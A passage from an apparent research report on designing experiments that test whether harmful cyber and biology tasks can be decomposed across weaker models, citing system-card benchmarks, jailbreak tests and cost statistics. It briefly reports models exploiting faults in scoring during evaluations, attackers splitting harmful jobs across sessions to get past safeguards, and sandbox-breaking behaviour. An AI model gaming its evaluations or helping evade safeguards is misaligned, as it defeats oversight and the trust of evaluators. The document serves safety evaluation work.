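| AI research: improving a small model (PostTrainBench Lite) | Score from 0 to 1 | – | 12 | One GPU for five hours |

The 2025 pattern partly holds. On some cyber tests, OpenAI still counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, but it now uses four or five attempts instead of 12. The biology scores are now plain accuracy, with no mention of a majority vote. Some of the AI research results are the share of tasks solved, while others measure how much the model improved something.

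ExploitBench's scoring is more lenient than an ordinary pass@5. If none of the five attempts fully succeeds, OpenAI counts every milestone that at least one of them reached. Two attempts that each reached a different four of the 16 milestones would together score eight. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warns that the model may have seen some of the flaws it was asked to exploit in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but remembered another and received full credit for exploiting that one.

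*GPT-6 Astra*, by noze, reports SRE-Bench results comparing retries with a stronger model. On the first attempt, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9%. With four attempts, Sol reached only 68.7%, well below Astra's rate with one. If all the tasks had been equally hard for Sol, four attempts would have taken it to 96%.

In Irregular's tests for the same card, the size of the gap between Astra and Sol depended on the measure. Astra solved nine of ten long cyber scenarios at least once, and Sol solved six. Astra's average success rate was 59%, more than double Sol's 27%. In tests of single skills, Astra averaged 100% in simulated network attacks but 52% in evasion, about the same as Sol. The evasion score probably matters more for a closely watched target.

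Anthropic also reports a mix of measures. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, lists AI research results including the best speed-up on one task, the average speed-up on another and the pass rate on a third. The best result tends to rise with more attempts even if the model stays the same, while the average doesn't. In biology, Anthropic has also used exercises with people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its finding that 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. That measures the labour a model saves, but gives little evidence of how often the resulting plans would work.

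For cyber, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The article doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't tell whether these are per-attempt rates. The difference between the models can reasonably be described as Mythos 5.2 finding about 10% more flaws, which might interest an attacker, or missing about 44% fewer, which might interest a defender.

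### Reasons, refusals and costs

OpenAI says its ExploitBench scoring follows the benchmark's intended method and more closely matches the public leaderboard. Those are good reasons to use it for comparing models, but they are unrelated to how many attempts an attacker would get.

The card's jailbreak tests measure whether a persistent user can talk the model into giving harmful help. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attack within a given budget. OpenAI chose this all-success rate for the defence because an attacker needs only one success.

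OpenAI also counts refusals on the main biology tests as successes, to get a cautious upper limit on what the model knows. This can move a score above OpenAI's threshold for concern. On a 60-question test with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63% without the adjustment and 90% with it, which corresponds to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and six wrong answers. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refusals out of its scores, and its method would give 86% on this test.

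The card reports resource use as well as success rates, but mostly in tokens. It plots ExploitGym success against tokens and gives the token total for all four SRE-Bench attempts. It also quotes Irregular's estimate that a success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. That ratio only compares two OpenAI models, so a reader who wants to compare either with a pipeline would still need the cost in dollars.

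None of the card's capability tests measures whether a combination of weaker models could match Astra. OpenAI does consider people who get around its safeguards by splitting a harmful job into permissible steps across several sessions, accounts or products, but this does not test weaker models.

### Starting from the threat case

A decomposition experiment should begin with a threat case, which describes the attack that the experiment represents. The threat case should include who the attacker is, what they need to achieve and what happens when an attempt fails. The experimenter can then work out how many real attempts the attacker gets, what checker the attacker has and how much they can spend.

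Two invented threat cases show how this determines which measure to use. In the running example, the pipeline succeeds in 5% of attempts at $0.50 each, and the strong baseline succeeds in 60% at $20 each. In the first case, a small group wants to find one flaw in a program it can run privately. It has $25, can test each output for almost nothing and alerts nobody when it fails. The right measure is the chance of at least one success for $25, which is 92% with 50 pipeline attempts and 60% with the single baseline attempt the group can afford.

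Now suppose the group wants to enter one closely watched network and expects to be locked out after three failures. It has plenty of money, so the right measure is the chance of success within three attempts, which is 14% for the pipeline and 94% for the baseline.

The experimenter may need hundreds of test runs to estimate these chances, even for an attacker who gets only three attempts. The number of test runs depends on the precision required and shouldn't be used as the k in pass@k.

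The threat case also determines who picks the output. If the attacker has no answer key, the pipeline has to choose one output using only the checker the attacker would have, and the experimenter should score that output alone. SRE-Bench's pass@4 uses the benchmark's own scoring to pick the best of four attempts, so it would overstate what such an attacker could get.

### Giving both sides the same help

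The baseline needs the same tools, checkers and budget as the pipeline, and it must also be free to divide the work itself. OpenAI allowed Astra up to 64 helper agents in its tests on a real browser and operating system, so restricting a strong model to one long conversation could understate what an attacker would get from the model.

Two further arms would make the result much easier to interpret. One gives the weaker models the whole task, to show whether dividing it helps. The other gives the strong model the pipeline's division of the task. If both kinds of model do equally well with that division, their success may be due mostly to the division or the software around it, as it was in Gowda's 3D-editing test.

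Safeguards can distort the comparison without the experimenter noticing. Help Net Security reports that when the public model Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a cyber request, Anthropic serves an answer from the older Opus 4.8 instead. An experimenter who used Fable as the strong baseline would partly be testing a weaker model. Where possible, the experimenter should use versions without safeguards on both sides of the comparison, as developers often do in their own tests. Otherwise, the experimenter should record every refusal and substituted answer.

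### Counting the work of dividing the task

Whoever divides the task should record the hours they spend, their expertise and any models they use. If the strong model helps design the pipeline, the experiment no longer shows what an attacker without that model could do, unless the attacker could download the design.

The log should include designs that didn't work. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 ways of dividing a task, runs each one 20 times, and every design has a true success rate of 5%. There is a 79% chance that at least one design will succeed three or more times, an observed rate of at least 15%. Reporting only the best design would then make the success rate look at least three times as high as it is, purely through luck.

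The remedy is to choose a design, stop changing it and then run it again from scratch, leaving the earlier runs out of the estimate. If the claim covers a class of tasks, the final test should use tasks that are new to the divider.

### What counts as "decomposes"?

The experimenter should decide before the final runs how close the pipeline has to come to the baseline. For example, they might count a task as decomposable if the pipeline has at least 80% of the baseline's chance of success under the threat case. For a catastrophic attack, a much lower threshold may make sense, because a pipeline with half the baseline's chance would still be alarming.

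It is easier to tell whether a model has crossed some developers' thresholds than others. OpenAI compares some biology scores with those of experts. On one test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, Astra scored 41%, below the threshold of 54%, which is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic checks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

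Anthropic's second biology threshold is harder to define. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes it as functionally replacing rare expert talent. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of this threshold but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would have crossed it. The complaint is fair, although a decision that draws on many kinds of evidence may not reduce to one number. A decomposition experiment compares two systems on a stated task, so there is less excuse for leaving its threshold vague.

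A relative threshold also needs a minimum level of success. In the running example, the baseline succeeds on all five attempts only 7.8% of the time. A pipeline that matched it would be of little use to an attacker who needs all five to succeed, so the experimenter should say how often a system must succeed to be a concern.

### How many runs are enough?

If every run fails, the number of runs determines which success rates the experimenter can rule out. The table gives the number of independent failures needed to rule out a success rate with 95% confidence, and what those runs would cost.

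| Success rate to rule out | Failures needed | Cost at $0.50 a run | Cost at $20 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $14.50 | $580 |
| 5% | 59 | $29.50 | $1,180 |
| 1% | 299 | $150 | $5,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $1,498 | $59,900 |

Ruling out a 1% success rate therefore takes about 300 failures in a row. If one run succeeds, the experimenter needs 473 runs in total to rule out the same rate.

When an experiment does produce successes, the precision of its cost per success depends mainly on how many there are. In the running example, 200 pipeline attempts would cost $100 and produce about ten successes, and 30 baseline attempts would cost $600 and produce about 18. With exactly ten and 18 successes, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 2.4% to 9% for the pipeline and 41% to 77% for the baseline.

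Assuming the cost per attempt is known, that experiment would put the cost per success between $6 and $21 for the pipeline and between $26 and $49 for the baseline, so the pipeline would be clearly cheaper. The pipeline's chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be between 71% and 99%, while the baseline's would be close to 100%. The pipeline's chance could therefore be above or below 80% of the baseline's, and the experimenter should report that comparison as inconclusive.

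### Publishing the counts

A record of every attempt is the most useful thing to publish. It should list the task, the result, the cost, the furthest stage reached, any refusal, and whether a failure would have ended the attacker's chances. It should also show which results the attacker's checker accepted and which were actually correct, so that readers can count the false positives. Readers can then calculate the measures in this report or recalculate costs at new prices.

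Experimenters also need a rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheats. According to *Section 2*, Anthropic excluded AI research trials in which Mythos Preview had exploited a fault in the scoring. OpenAI scores such trials as zero in PostTrainBench Lite. Suppose that the model succeeds without cheating in three of ten attempts and cheats in two others. The success rate is 50% if the cheats count as successes, 37.5% if they are excluded and 30% if they count as failures. For a decomposition experiment, counting them as failures is usually best, because a real attacker would have paid for those attempts and got nothing. However, if the model might have succeeded without cheating, the experimenter should fix the fault and rerun the test.

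Some details are too dangerous to publish. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, but reported that its first success took 29 hours on the browser and under 12 hours on the operating system. OpenAI also showed its detailed biological threat scenarios only to trusted outsiders. Experimenters could share a sensitive threat case in the same way and still publish the counts and costs.

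### The running example, measure by measure

In the next table, the pipeline from the running example passes a success measure if its chance of success is at least 80% of the baseline's, and passes a cost measure if it costs no more per success than the baseline. The figures assume independent attempts and known success rates.

| Measure | Pipeline | Strong baseline | Does the task decompose? |
|---|---|---|---|
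| Success on one attempt | 5% | 60% | No |
| At least one success in 50 attempts each | 92% | Nearly 100% | Yes |
| At least one success for $25 | 92% | 60% | Yes |
| Cost per success, model fees only | $10 | $33 | Yes |
| Cost per success with $5 of human checking per attempt | $110 | $42 | No |
| Success within three attempts | 14% | 94% | No |
| Ever succeeding, if each try has a 30% chance of ending the series | 14% | 67% | No |
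| Five successes in five attempts | 0.00003% | 7.8% | No |

The pipeline does well when the attacker needs only one success and can retry cheaply, but it fails when the attacker needs reliable success or has few tries.

### Doesn't this let readers pick the verdict they like?

A developer defending a restriction on its model could quote the last row, and a company selling a cheaper system could quote the fourth. Publishing every measure might therefore worsen the argument about small models and software flaws, because each side would have more numbers to choose from.

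Fixing the threat case in advance prevents much of this, because it determines which measure is the main result before anyone knows the results. The other measures are still worth publishing for people with different threat cases, but they can't replace the main result afterwards. The laboratory trial with novices worked this way, so readers could tell that its more encouraging pooled estimate came from a later analysis. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) similarly separates the evaluations it uses to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments".

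An experimenter could still choose a threat case that favours the answer they want. Publishing the plan beforehand would make this easier to spot, and having someone with no stake in the result write the threat case would make it harder to do. People would still disagree about which attacks matter most, but critics would at least have to argue about how many tries an attacker gets, whether the attacker can recognise a success and how much money they can spend, and evidence can help answer each of these questions.

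The correct conclusion can also differ between threat cases. In the running example, the pipeline could replace the strong model for the group searching a program privately, but not for the group trying to enter a watched network. A developer would have little reason to expect that restricting the strong model would stop the first group, though it might still hold back the second.
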